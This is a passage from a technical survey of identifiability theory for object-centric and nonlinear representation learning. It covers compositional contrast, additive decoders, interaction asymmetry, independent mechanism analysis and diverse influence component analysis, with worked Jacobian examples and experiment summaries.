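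The condition is stricter than it looks, because they also let each slot take any value regardless of the others. As a result, a pixel that depends on the ball for any position of the ball never depends on the cup. Suppose a pixel depends on the ball when the ball is at position a. It then doesn't depend on the cup, and by continuity the same holds after any small movement of the cup. Such a movement therefore changes neither the pixel nor the rate at which it changes with the ball's position. Repeated small movements can take the cup anywhere, and the pixel still depends on the ball alone. If the pixel depended on the cup for some other position of the ball, the same argument with the roles exchanged would make it depend on the cup when the ball is at a, which is a contradiction.

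So each pixel always belongs to the same slot, and two objects can't affect the same pixel, even at different times. Moving objects can satisfy the condition only if the latent space excludes the values at which they would overlap.

### No slot splits in two

A compositional map may still have two objects in one slot. If one slot held a ball and a cup and another held a plate and a spoon, a learner could equally well pair the ball with the plate and the cup with the spoon. Brady and colleagues exclude this by requiring irreducibility. Take the pixels that depend on a slot and divide them into two nonempty sets, S₁ and S₂. If J_S denotes the rows of the Jacobian for the pixels in S, every such division must satisfy

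rank(J_{S₁∪S₂}) < rank(J_{S₁}) + rank(J_{S₂}).

The rank of J_S is the number of independent ways the latent variables can change the pixels in S. The inequality means that the two parts share latent information. For example, the two sides of a ball share latent information because they move together.

Here are two possible slots with two latent variables and three pixels each.

| | Irreducible slot | Reducible slot |
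|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Pixel 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pixel 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

In both slots, the three rows together have rank 2. In the irreducible slot, any division puts one pixel, with rank 1, in one group and two pixels, with a combined rank of 2, in the other. These ranks add up to 3, which is more than the rank of the three rows together. In the reducible slot, separating pixel 1 from the others gives two groups of rank 1, and these ranks add up to 2. Pixel 1 depends only on the first latent variable and the other pixels only on the second, so this slot contains two objects.

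A slot can be reducible even if its Jacobian has no zeros. If the rows are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, −1), every pixel depends on both latent variables, but the first two pixels change only with z₁ + z₂ and the third only with z₁ − z₂. Rank can still be used to detect this because it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates within the slot. A slot with two or more latent variables also needs more pixels than latent variables to be irreducible, because however independent rows are split into two groups, the ranks of the groups add up to the total rank. This requirement excludes models that copy the observations.

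What counts as an object depends on which latent variables vary. Two lamps fixed to a wall, with brightnesses that vary independently, are two objects. If they hang from a bar that also moves sideways, the Jacobian's rows for each lamp's pixels have rank 2, but the rows for both lamps together have rank 3 rather than 4, because the lamps share the bar's movement. The two lamps then count as one object.

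### A proof by counting capacity

Suppose the true and learned maps are both compositional, have the same numbers of slots and latent variables, and produce the same images. As before, J_f̂ = J_f·T, where T is invertible. The Jacobian rows for any set of pixels therefore have the same rank in both models. Mixing can cancel individual entries of the Jacobian but can't change these ranks, so the proof doesn't need a no-cancellation condition.

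The Jacobian rows for pixels that depend on a single slot have rank at most M. The whole Jacobian has rank KM, so the rows for all the pixels of one slot together have rank exactly M. Ranks add across slots because pixels in different slots depend on different latent variables.

Now suppose that one learned slot affects pixels of two true objects, A and B.

1. If the slot affected all of A's pixels and at least one of B's, those pixels would have rank at least M + 1. The slot has only M latent variables, so this is impossible.
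2. The slot therefore affects only some of A's pixels, and the rest depend on other learned slots. In the learned model, the ranks of these two parts add up to the rank of A.
3. The ranks are the same in the true model, so A is reducible, which contradicts the assumption.

Each learned slot therefore affects the pixels of exactly one object, and by counting, each object has its own slot. If the ball's latent variables also changed the learned slot for the cup, they would change the cup's pixels, because that slot's columns have full rank, but compositionality rules this out. So T has one invertible block per object, and by continuity the matching between slots and objects is the same everywhere.

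Suppose two objects have the irreducible pattern, and one learned slot takes the first pixel of each. These two pixels use both of the slot's latent variables. The remaining pixels have rank 2 in each object, so the other learned slot would need four latent variables but has only two. With the reducible pattern, the remaining pixels have rank 1 in each object, so the other slot needs only two latent variables and this division of the pixels is possible.

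### The compositional contrast

Brady and colleagues turn compositionality into a training penalty, the compositional contrast:

C(f̂, ẑ) = Σₙ Σₖ<ⱼ ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂ẑₖ‖ · ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂ẑⱼ‖,

where n runs over pixels, and ẑₖ and ẑⱼ are whole slots. The sum is zero exactly when no pixel depends on two slots. If an autoencoder brings both the reconstruction error and the contrast to zero on data that meet the assumptions, it recovers every slot.

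To test this, they drew Gaussian latent variables, passed each slot through the same small network, and joined the outputs. Each slot had three latent variables and 20 observed variables of its own. They trained 180 models, using ten random seeds for each combination of slot count (two, three or five) and penalty weight (six values from 0 to 10). Their slot identifiability score (SIS) is the R² between each learned slot and its matching true slot, minus the highest R² with any other true slot.

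Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, while models that did not reduce the contrast scored worse. The trend was similar when the latent variables were correlated, using a version of the score without the subtraction. The plots include each model at every fourth pass through the data, so part of the trend reflects training progress.

They also trained three existing object-centric models (Slot Attention, MONet and an autoencoder that decodes each slot separately) on 90,000 computer-generated images of two to four shapes. The contrast fell during training in all three models, although none of them penalises it. SIS tended to be higher when contrast and reconstruction error were lower.

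The models had four slots of 16 latent variables each, but each shape was described by five factors, so the models had spare capacity that the theorem does not allow. Learned slots also contained information about objects other than their own. Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder does not use this extra information. If so, a model could draw each object from one slot even though that slot's values reflected other objects too.

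### Four conditions on how objects affect an image

Matthes and colleagues place compositionality in a family of conditions they call mechanistic independence. Each condition must hold at every latent value and has its own version of irreducibility.

| Condition | Requirement | What it means for images |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No pixel depends on two objects | Excludes shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion |
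| Sparsity gap | Any mixture of objects has more nonzero Jacobian entries | Allows some pixels to depend on several objects |
| Mutual non-inclusion | No latent variable's support lies inside that of another object's latent variable | Allows partial occlusion, shadows and reflections, unless an object is visible only in its reflection |
| Vanishing cross-derivatives | All n-th derivatives that involve two objects are zero | For n = 2, allows transparency if colours add exactly, but generally excludes occlusion, shadows and reflections |

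Disjoint supports imply the other three conditions. Columns with disjoint supports can't cancel, so mixing them adds nonzero entries. If a pixel depends on the ball, it doesn't depend on the cup, even at nearby latent values, so the cross-derivative is zero. The sparsity gap also implies mutual non-inclusion if we use the coordinates with the fewest nonzero entries. Mutual non-inclusion extends the earlier condition on single footprints to groups.

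Matthes and colleagues also describe the objects as connected components of a graph. For disjoint supports, the graph has one node for each latent variable and an edge between two nodes if some pixel depends on both. Two objects with the irreducible pattern above give four nodes in two connected pairs. A learned variable that mixes the objects joins the pairs into one component. The slot with rows (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, −1) is connected in the coordinates z₁ and z₂ but disconnected in the coordinates z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The number of objects is therefore the largest number of components that any choice of coordinates can give. A similar result holds for n = 2 if edges join variables whose cross-derivative is nonzero.

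### When objects share pixels

The sparsity gap is harder to check than the other conditions, because comparing objects in pairs is not enough. Matthes and colleagues give an example with three latent variables and six pixels, whose Jacobian columns are (1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Any two columns share only one pixel, so mixing two of them always adds nonzero entries. But the sum of all three is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which also has three nonzero entries, so replacing one column with it leaves the total number of nonzero entries at nine.

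They tried the compositional contrast as a trainable substitute for the sparsity gap. They prove that it works in a linear example with five pixels, where two equal z₁, two equal z₂ and one equals z₁ + z₂. In the true coordinates, only the shared pixel contributes to the contrast, which is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the shared pixel depends on only one latent variable and so contributes nothing, but each of the other four contributes ½, for a total of 2. They show that the true coordinates, up to order and scale, minimise the contrast among all linear changes of coordinates whose determinant is not too small. The determinant must be restricted because the contrast, like the L1 penalty, depends on scale.

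The substitute stops working when objects share too many pixels. Suppose each of two latent variables alone affects m pixels, and the two share s pixels that equal z₁ + z₂. The contrast is then s in the true coordinates and m after the rotation. These are equal when s = m, and when s is larger, the rotated model is preferred because its contrast is lower.

Matthes and colleagues trained 120 autoencoders on synthetic data in which neighbouring slots shared 0%, 5%, 20% or 50% of their observed variables. They used two, three or five slots, two penalty weights and five seeds. With small overlaps, models with a low contrast and a low reconstruction error still recovered the slots. More training runs ended in bad local minima when the overlaps were larger.

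At 50%, a slot with one neighbour has as many shared variables as unshared ones, which is the ratio at which the linear example ties. With three or five slots, the inner slots share two-thirds of their variables. Some of the failures at 50% may therefore occur because the penalty is lower for a wrong model, which better optimisation would not fix.

### Additive decoders

If the cross-derivatives vanish with n = 2, an image is a sum of separate images, one for each object. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues had already studied this case in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), using a decoder of the form f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B), where B runs over the groups of latent variables. They give conditions under which an additive decoder that reconstructs the data exactly must recover the groups. The latent variables may be dependent, and their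 possible values may form a region of almost any shape. For two balls moving in a plane, each learned group describes one ball, though perhaps along different axes.

The theorem also requires the observation map to be sufficiently nonlinear, because a linear map is additive in every coordinate system. Some nonlinear maps also fail this requirement. If x = (z₁² + z₂², z₁, z₂), a rotation leaves the first observation equal to ẑ₁² + ẑ₂², so the rotated model is still additive. If x = (z₁², z₂², z₁, z₂), a 45-degree rotation introduces the product ẑ₁ẑ₂, so the model is no longer additive. Matthes and colleagues require that no combination of the first derivatives and the other groups' second derivatives reproduce a group's own second derivatives.

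Lachapelle and colleagues point out that their results still apply if a known invertible function, such as the exponential, acts on the sum. This might seem to cover the ball and the lamp. If the brightness z₂ multiplies every pixel and no pixel is black, then log xᵢ = log z₂ + hᵢ(z₁), where hᵢ depends only on the ball's position. But log z₂ enters linearly, so the nonlinearity requirement fails. A rival with ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = log z₂ + φ(z₁) gives

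log xᵢ = ẑ₂ + hᵢ(ẑ₁) − φ(ẑ₁),

which is also additive. In this rival, the scene itself becomes lighter or darker as the ball moves, and the lamp compensates. Its first variable gives the ball's position correctly, but its second does not measure the lamp's brightness.

An additive decoder can also generate combinations that never appeared in training. If the training images never showed both balls high up, a decoder that had learned to produce each ball in a high position could still generate that image by adding the two pictures. In simulations by Lachapelle and colleagues, a non-additive decoder failed both to separate the latent variables and to produce new combinations.

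Most object-centric models, however, are not additive. They multiply each object's picture by a mask and normalise the masks to sum to 1 at every pixel, so each mask depends on all the objects. The separately decoding autoencoder that Brady and colleagues tested also uses masks of this kind. Lachapelle and colleagues prove their theorem for simpler, additive models and offer it as a partial explanation of why the masked models work.

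### Interaction asymmetry

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, start from the idea that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. A car can move without changing the street, but its front half can't move without its back half. They measure complexity by the order of the derivatives involved:

- Two groups have no interaction if no pixel depends on both at the same latent value.
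- They have at most first-order interaction if neither changes the effect of the other, so their second cross-derivatives are zero.
- They have at most second-order interaction if all third derivatives that involve both are zero. The product z₁z₂ is an example.

The assumption is that, for some n, different slots have at most n-th order interaction, but no slot can be split into two parts that have at most n-th order interaction. Setting n = 0 gives compositionality, and n = 1 gives additive decoders. They proved identifiability up to n = 2, under further assumptions, and conjectured that it holds for larger n. Matthes and colleagues later proved a version for every order, though they consider higher-order derivatives infeasible to compute in practice. Their version still does not cover a lamp that multiplies the ball's picture, because the interaction has no finite order unless the pixel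 values are polynomials in the ball's position.

In practice, *Interaction Asymmetry* uses a variational autoencoder whose decoder is a Transformer. The Transformer's attention weights determine how slots interact when it generates a pixel, so penalising those weights approximates penalising the interactions themselves and takes little compute. On two synthetic image data sets, Sprites and CLEVR6, the model separated objects better with the penalty than without it. In preliminary results, it performed about as well as Slot Attention, which has more built-in assumptions about objects.

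### From local to global recovery

The theorems of Matthes and colleagues first establish recovery near each latent value. Following a path from one latent value to another extends this to the whole latent space. As before, the matching between slots and objects can't change along the path because T stays invertible.

The latent region must also remain connected when one object's latent variables are held fixed. Suppose the region is shaped like the letter C, with z₁ running horizontally and z₂ vertically. For some values of z₁, the possible values of z₂ lie in two separate arms. A learned variable could then be one function of z₁ in the upper arm and a different function in the lower arm, even though near every point it depends only on z₁. Matthes and colleagues also require the true map to be locally one-to-one, every loop in the latent region to be shrinkable to a point, and every path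 of images to correspond to a path of learned latent values.

These conditions don't require the observation map to be invertible overall, which matters for scenes with interchangeable objects. If two balls look alike, exchanging their latent variables gives the same picture. Matthes and colleagues apply their theorem to two such balls that never overlap. Strictly, the loop condition fails here, because one ball can circle the other and no deformation undoes that loop without a collision. They also give a relaxed version that covers this case if the learned latent space is connected and the learned map, like the observation map, is two-to-one.

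They tested this with an additive decoder on 300,000 training images of two non-overlapping balls whose colours ranged from green to red. After they matched the balls to the slots in each image, the SIS averaged 99.6 out of 100 over five seeds. The encoder still had to jump abruptly somewhere on any path that exchanged the balls, because the two slots had to swap roles, but the jump was not visible in the reconstructions.

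Occlusion also limits recovery. When a large ball hides a small one, every position of the small ball behind the large one gives the same image, so no model can determine whether the small ball has moved. The guarantee still holds wherever both balls are visible.

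## Conditions that allow every latent variable to affect every observation

The sparsity conditions need zeros in the Jacobian, and some processes may not have any. Nguyen and Fu give the example of transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of genes. One factor can influence many genes directly, and weaker influences may link it to many others. If every latent variable affects every observation, neither the positions nor the number of nonzero entries can distinguish the variables. The entries still differ in size and sign. One approach uses these differences by requiring the Jacobian's columns to be orthogonal, and another by requiring its rows to point in sufficiently varied directions.

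### Orthogonal influences

Gresele and colleagues start from an idea in causality research, that the separate parts of a natural process are not tuned to one another. For example, when several people talk at once in a room, each speaker's position affects how their voice reaches the microphones, but speakers normally don't choose their positions to suit one another's. Each column of the Jacobian describes how one latent variable affects the observations. To express the lack of tuning, they require these columns to be orthogonal at every value of the latent variables, and call the approach independent mechanism analysis (IMA). They also assume, as is usual, that the latent variables are statistically independent.

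With equal numbers of latent and observed variables, the IMA contrast measures how far a map is from meeting this requirement:

c(z) = Σⱼ log‖column j of J_f(z)‖ − log|det J_f(z)|.

The determinant gives the volume of the box that the columns span. The product of their lengths is the volume the box would have if they met at right angles. Slanting a box while keeping its side lengths fixed reduces its volume, so the contrast is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal. Its average over the latent distribution can serve as a training penalty.

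If x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its columns have lengths 1 and √2 and its determinant is 1, so the contrast is log(1 · √2 / 1), about 0.35. If the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, both columns have length √2 and the determinant has absolute value 2, so the contrast is log(√2 · √2 / 2) = 0, even though every entry of the Jacobian is nonzero. A sparse Jacobian can also fail the requirement that its columns be orthogonal. In the three-variable pattern with six dependencies, any two columns are both nonzero in exactly one row, so their inner product is a single nonzero product.

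Rescaling a latent variable multiplies the length of its Jacobian column and the determinant by the same factor, so the contrast, unlike the L1 penalty, does not depend on scale. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the contrast to cases with more observations than latent variables by replacing log|det J_f| with ½ log det(J_fᵀJ_f).

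Orthogonality can help with the photograph, where the ball's footprint lies inside the lamp's. If the picture is x = z₂h(z₁), where z₁ is the ball's position and z₂ is the brightness, the Jacobian's columns are z₂h′(z₁) and h(z₁). They are orthogonal exactly when the sum of the squared pixel values stays the same as the ball moves. This holds, at least approximately, for a ball that stays in the frame on an evenly lit, plain table. In the rival model that additive decoders could not rule out, moving the ball also changed the light. That model's columns are not orthogonal, so the contrast excludes it.

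### Which false solutions the contrast excludes

In Darmois's construction, each observation depends on only the first few learned variables, so the Jacobian is triangular. An invertible triangular matrix has orthogonal columns only if it is diagonal, which would make the observations independent. Gresele and colleagues therefore prove that every Darmois solution has a positive contrast if at least two observed variables are dependent. They also exclude the measure-preserving maps built from a rotation, but only when the true map preserves angles and the rotation does more than exchange the non-Gaussian variables.

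A positive contrast rules out a false solution only if the true contrast is zero. Suppose the latent variables in the example with x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂ are standard Gaussians. The true model then has a contrast of 0.35, while Darmois's construction has 0.11 and the model that uses the principal components of the data as latent variables has zero.

Requiring orthogonal Jacobian columns and independent latent variables can also leave more than one solution. If the observations are two independent standard Gaussians, one model can use them directly as its latent variables, and another can use their radius and angle, which are also independent. The Jacobian has orthogonal columns in both models. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, construct such solutions for any smooth, rotationally symmetric distribution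 of observations. They regard these distributions as special cases that a future theorem would have to exclude, much as linear ICA excludes Gaussians.

If the latent variables can be dependent, orthogonal Jacobian columns are not enough to identify them. For example, polar and Cartesian coordinates both give orthogonal columns for any distribution of points that avoids the origin. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) nevertheless argues that orthogonality helps to identify dependent latent variables. In its model, the latent variables are generated one after another from independent noise, so the Jacobian from noise to observations is a matrix with orthogonal columns times a triangular matrix. This product resembles a QR decomposition, which is essentially unique for a given matrix. But the observations do not determine the Jacobian, because the noise variables can be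 replaced by others, so a further restriction is needed.

To test the contrast, Gresele and colleagues generated data with Möbius maps, a family of angle-preserving maps. They learned Darmois solutions for 1,000 random maps with two latent variables, and all had contrasts clearly above zero. They then trained 50 models per setting with five and seven latent variables. Adding the contrast as a penalty to maximum-likelihood training improved the MCC, and penalty weights of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results. This comparison was better controlled than the early sparsity experiments because it used the same kind of data with and without the penalty. However, the true maps satisfied the assumption exactly.

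### Conformal, orthogonal and volume-preserving maps

Buchholz and colleagues compared three classes of maps, assuming independent latent variables.

| Class | Condition on the Jacobian | Equations at each point for ten latent variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Orthogonal columns of equal length | 54 | Identifiable |
| Orthogonal | Orthogonal columns of any length | 45 | Locally identifiable |
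| Volume-preserving | Determinant 1 | 1 | Not identifiable |

Conformal maps preserve angles. If two conformal models produce the same observations, the change of latent coordinates between them is also conformal. Liouville proved that a conformal map from a space of three or more dimensions to itself can only shift, rotate, reflect and rescale, possibly combined with an inversion that turns distances from some point into their reciprocals. If the latent variables are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, they are determined up to their order, their signs, a shift and one common scale. Conformal maps are far more varied in two dimensions, but Buchholz and colleagues prove the same result for two latent variables confined to bounded intervals. These results also apply to images with many more pixels than latent variables, because the change of coordinates stays within the latent space.

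Orthogonal maps are much more flexible, so the guarantee for them is weak. Suppose we know the map at one time, and it then changes smoothly while staying orthogonal. If we also know how it behaves near the edge of the latent region at all later times, the distribution of observations determines the rest. Gradually deforming an orthogonal map only in the interior of the region therefore either breaks orthogonality or changes the distribution. The theorem does not rule out a completely different orthogonal map that gives the same distribution but cannot be reached by such a deformation. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable, but *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) still describes this question as incompletely understood.

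Volume preservation does not constrain a map enough to make the latent variables identifiable. If the latent variables are uniform on a square, one can rotate the points inside a disc by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre and falls to zero at the edge. This mixes the latent variables without changing any areas or the distribution. Buchholz and colleagues construct similar families of maps for any sufficiently smooth latent density, even when that density is known. The GIN networks in the first sparsity experiments preserve volume, but this property alone does not guarantee identifiability.

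Real maps will satisfy such equations only approximately. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study maps that are close to local isometries, which are conformal maps whose Jacobian columns all have length 1. They prove that the latent variables can then be recovered up to a linear map and a small error, and that independence of the latent variables approximately removes the linear ambiguity. The errors may still be large in practice. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) considers decoders that stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The representations from two such decoders agree up to a shift, rotation or reflection, with an error of at most c√(L² + 2L) times the diameter of the latent region, where c depends on the dimension. For L = 0.01, a distortion of 1%, this bound is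 about 0.14c times the diameter.

Buchholz and Schölkopf also show that training can miss the correct solution even when an exact theorem guarantees identifiability. They took two Gaussian latent variables and a piecewise linear map that approximated a rotation whose angle varied with radius. In theory, this map is identifiable up to a linear transformation. They started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it to a simple orthogonal transformation of the data. The wrong model fitted almost equally well, and the autoencoder's bias toward simple geometry outweighed the difference in fit.

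### Gradients that spread out

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, by Nguyen and Fu, concerns the rows of the Jacobian instead. Row i is the gradient of xᵢ, which one can plot as a point with one coordinate per latent variable. The condition, sufficiently diverse influence, has two parts for d latent variables:

1. At each latent value, all gradients lie in a weighted L1 ball, Σₖ|yₖ|/wₖ ≤ 1, and their convex hull contains the largest ellipsoid that fits in the ball. (The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.)
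2. The boundary of the hull touches this ellipsoid only where the ball itself does.

For two latent variables with equal weights, the L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The largest ellipse in it is a circle of radius 0.71 that touches the middle of each edge. If four gradients are at the corners, their hull is the whole diamond and the condition holds. If one gradient moves along an edge from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), the lower right side of the hull cuts into the circle and the condition fails. With four observations, each must therefore depend on a single latent variable, which is close to the anchor condition. Nguyen and Fu give a minimum of 2d observations for d latent variables, which is four in this example.

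No gradient needs a zero entry if two gradients lie near each corner. For example, the points (0.9, ±0.1), (−0.9, ±0.1), (±0.1, 0.9) and (±0.1, −0.9) form an octagon that contains the circle. None of their coordinates is zero, so every observation depends on both latent variables.

### Why the largest volume identifies the latent variables

Nguyen and Fu train an autoencoder to maximise the average of log det(J_f̂ᵀJ_f̂), while requiring it to reconstruct every observation exactly and limiting the L1 norm of each row of J_f̂ to at most C. The determinant is the squared volume that the columns of J_f̂ span. Without the limit on the rows, the model could increase the determinant indefinitely by shrinking the range of the latent variables, because a one-unit change in a latent variable would then have a larger effect on the observations.

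Rotating the diamond by 45 degrees shows why this works. Its corners then stick out of the original diamond, and their L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.41. To satisfy the constraint, the rival model has to divide both coordinates by 1.41, which halves the volume.

The proof covers every invertible T. Take all weights and C to be 1.

1. Since J_f̂ = J_f·T, the learned volume is |det T| times the true one. The learner therefore maximises |det T|.
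2. Let g be a true gradient, written as a row. The learned gradient gT has an L1 norm of at most 1 exactly when g·(Tu) ≤ 1 for every vector u whose entries are all 1 or −1. The same inequality must hold throughout the hull, including the ball of radius 1/√d inside it. So Tu has length at most √d.
3. The average of ‖Tu‖² over all such u is the sum of the squared entries of T, which is therefore at most d. It follows that |det T| ≤ 1, with equality only if T is a rotation or reflection.
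4. The true model reaches this bound, so the learned one must too. By the second part of the condition, T then turns every vector of 1s and −1s into another such vector. Only a signed permutation does this.

Each step of the proof concerns the Jacobians at one latent value. The latent variables may therefore depend on each other in any way that still lets them vary separately, and no entry of the Jacobians has to be zero.

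Nguyen and Fu allow the weights to vary with the whole latent vector, but the proof removes them by stretching each latent variable separately, which is possible only if wₖ depends on zₖ alone. In the photograph, a brighter lamp increases the effect of moving the ball on every pixel, so the weight for the ball's position depends on the brightness and can't be removed this way. The proof then has no model that attains the maximum everywhere.

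A second theorem requires the diversity condition at only finitely many latent values. It also assumes that the difference in log-volume, a single number, bounds the distance between any two settings of the network's parameters. No network with several parameters can satisfy this assumption, because many different settings give the same volume.

### The price of a dense Jacobian

A completely dense Jacobian needs far more than 2d observations. The circle touches the middle of every edge of the diamond, so each edge needs two gradients, one on either side of its midpoint. A gradient at a corner lies on two edges, but a gradient without zeros lies on only one, so a dense Jacobian with two latent variables needs at least eight gradients, as in the octagon. With d latent variables, the L1 ball has 2ᵈ faces and each needs d gradients, so a dense Jacobian needs at least d·2ᵈ observations, which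 is 160 for five latent variables and 10,240 for ten.

The proof would still work if we added the negative of every gradient, because −u is an allowed vector whenever u is. This halves the number of gradients needed, though that number still grows exponentially. It also removes Nguyen and Fu's requirement that a latent variable raise some observations and lower others. They argue that the condition becomes easier to satisfy with more observations, since random gradients gradually fill the ball. But gradients drawn from a continuous distribution inside the ball almost never lie exactly on its faces, so any finite number of them satisfies the condition only approximately.

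An approximate version of the condition is much easier to satisfy, since the convex hull of 2d gradients close to the corners almost contains the ellipsoid. Each latent variable then has observations that depend almost entirely on it, so the Jacobian is dense but its rows for those observations are nearly sparse.

Strong mixed effects can also make the method fail. In the earlier example with x₁ = 3z₁ + 3z₂, x₂ = z₁ and x₃ = z₂, the true model has the fewest nonzero entries, but a rotated model has a lower L1 penalty. Volume maximisation fails too. After a 45-degree rotation, the largest L1 norm of any row falls from 6 to 4.24. Both columns of the rotated model can then grow by a factor of 1.41, which at least doubles its volume.

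### Experiments on synthetic data and simulated cells

Nguyen and Fu tested the method on three kinds of mixture. Mixture A is linear with correlated Gaussian latent variables, and mixture B adds a mild distortion to each observation. Mixture C uses random neural networks, and half of its observations are each dominated by one latent variable. The table gives the average MCC over ten trials with five latent variables and 60 observations.

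| Method | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume maximisation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| L1 penalty | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| IMA contrast | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder without penalty | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The comparison uses mixtures built to approximate the paper's own condition, so it does not show which method would do best on other data. The penalty weights were also chosen on validation data with known latent variables, which are not available in practice.

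Volume maximisation's advantage over the L1 penalty depended on having many observations. With three latent variables in mixture C, its nonlinear R² fell from 0.90 with 40 observations to 0.71 with ten and 0.64 with five. The L1 penalty scored 0.80, 0.75 and 0.78, so it did better with ten and five observations.

A more realistic test used SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. Five transcription factors controlled 178 genes in 20,000 simulated cells. The main links came from a database of mouse genes, and weaker random links were added. Volume maximisation reached an MCC of about 1, against 0.66 for the L1 penalty and 0.57 for the plain autoencoder. Each learned variable predicted one factor almost perfectly and the others hardly at all. The main links were at least one and a half times as strong as any added link, and some genes had only one main regulator, so the data probably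 came close to the condition.

In an experiment on handwritten digits with ten latent variables and 1,024 pixels, some learned variables gradually turned one digit into another, but others had no clear meaning or distorted the images. A completely dense Jacobian could not have met even the weaker form of the condition exactly, because that would need 5,120 pixels.

### Images, genes and neural activations

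Ghosh and colleagues give a reason to expect orthogonality when there are many observations. If the direction of each latent variable's influence, given by its column of the Jacobian, is drawn independently and uniformly at random, the columns are nearly orthogonal with high probability. For 1,024 pixels, the cosine of the angle between two such columns typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. But latent variables don't influence images in random directions. Two lamps shining on the same table brighten some of the same pixels, so their columns have a positive inner product and can't be orthogonal. Sparsity is more plausible for small separate objects, whose columns are orthogonal anyway because they share no pixels.

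Measuring a trained decoder doesn't settle whether the true map is orthogonal. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses decoder Jacobians to assess the orthogonality and sparsity of features learned from images. Buchholz and Schölkopf note that training a variational autoencoder already favours orthogonality, so a low contrast could reflect the training method instead of the process that generated the images.

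Diverse influence seems most plausible for gene expression, where a factor may dominate some genes while weakly affecting many others. Exact orthogonality would require the products of two factors' effects to sum to zero over all genes, and there is no obvious biological reason why they would. The theorem also assumes noiseless observations, but real measurements are noisy.

For neural activations, whether the sparsity and diversity conditions are suitable depends largely on whether the individual coordinates are meaningful, because rotating the activation vector changes the footprints and the L1 norms of the gradients and so can make these conditions hold or fail. Rotation doesn't change the IMA contrast. With 4,096 activations, orthogonality allows at most 4,096 latent variables and the diversity condition, as stated, at most 2,048. If a network represents more concepts than it has activations,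 and those concepts can all vary separately, the Jacobian can't have full column rank and none of these theorems applies.

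## Latent states over time: variation, sparse transitions and tasks

Unlike a single photograph, a video shows how the latent variables change, and it often comes with a record of the time, the conditions or someone's actions. This extra information can make the latent variables identifiable even if the observation map is an arbitrary invertible function with a dense Jacobian. The assumptions then concern how the latent distribution varies, or which past states and actions affect the present state.

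### How many labels are enough

Let u be an observed label, such as the time of day, and suppose that the latent variables are independent given u. (Papers call u an auxiliary variable.) Two observationally equivalent models give the same distribution of observations under every label. Their latent densities differ by the factor |det T|, which does not depend on u and so cancels when we compare two labels. Choose one label as a reference, and let Δᵢ be the log density of zᵢ under another label minus its log density under the reference. Then

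Σᵢ Δ̂ᵢ(ẑᵢ) = Σᵢ Δᵢ(zᵢ).

Now differentiate with respect to two learned variables, ẑⱼ and ẑₖ. No term on the left contains both, so

0 = Σᵢ [Δᵢ″·TᵢⱼTᵢₖ + Δᵢ′·∂²zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ∂ẑₖ].

Each label gives one such equation in the same 2n unknowns, which are the n products TᵢⱼTᵢₖ and n second derivatives. The rank condition of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner requires the coefficient vectors (Δ₁″, …, Δₙ″, Δ₁′, …, Δₙ′) of 2n labels, not counting the reference, to be linearly independent. All the unknowns are then zero, so no true latent variable depends on two learned ones. Under this condition, 2n + 1 labels are enough for component-wise identifiability.

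For the ball and the lamp, n is 2, so five labels are enough if they differ in the right ways. Suppose position z₁ and brightness z₂ are standard Gaussians under the reference label, and each of the other four labels changes one parameter of these distributions.

| Change from the reference | Δ₁″ | Δ₂″ | Δ₁′ | Δ₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position rises by 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean brightness rises by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
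| Variance of position halves | −1 | 0 | −z₁ | 0 |
| Variance of brightness halves | 0 | −1 | 0 | −z₂ |

The determinant of these entries is 1 at every latent value, so the condition holds. If only the means changed, the first two columns would be zero and no number of labels would be enough. This failure is unavoidable because rotating two independent Gaussians of variance 1 gives two variables that are also independent Gaussians of variance 1 under every label, with different means.

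*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) extends a related theorem for exponential families, which Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 for a method called iVAE. In these families, the part of each latent variable's log density that depends on the label is a sum of k fixed functions of that variable, with weights set by the label. For a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, the functions are z and z². With n latent variables there are kn weights, and the theorem requires kn + 1 labels for which subtracting the first label's vector of weights from each of the others gives linearly independent vectors. The fixed functions of the true latent variables are then linear combinations of those of the learned ones, plus constants.

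If only the means change, k is 1 and the theorem gives linear identifiability. Three labels are then enough for two latent variables, provided the three pairs of means do not lie on a line. If the variances change too, k is 2 and the linear ambiguity disappears, because both z₁ and z₁² must be linear combinations of ẑ₁, ẑ₁², ẑ₂ and ẑ₂². If z₁ depended on both learned variables, its square would contain products of the two, which are not among those four terms.

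In a time series, past states can also play the role of labels.

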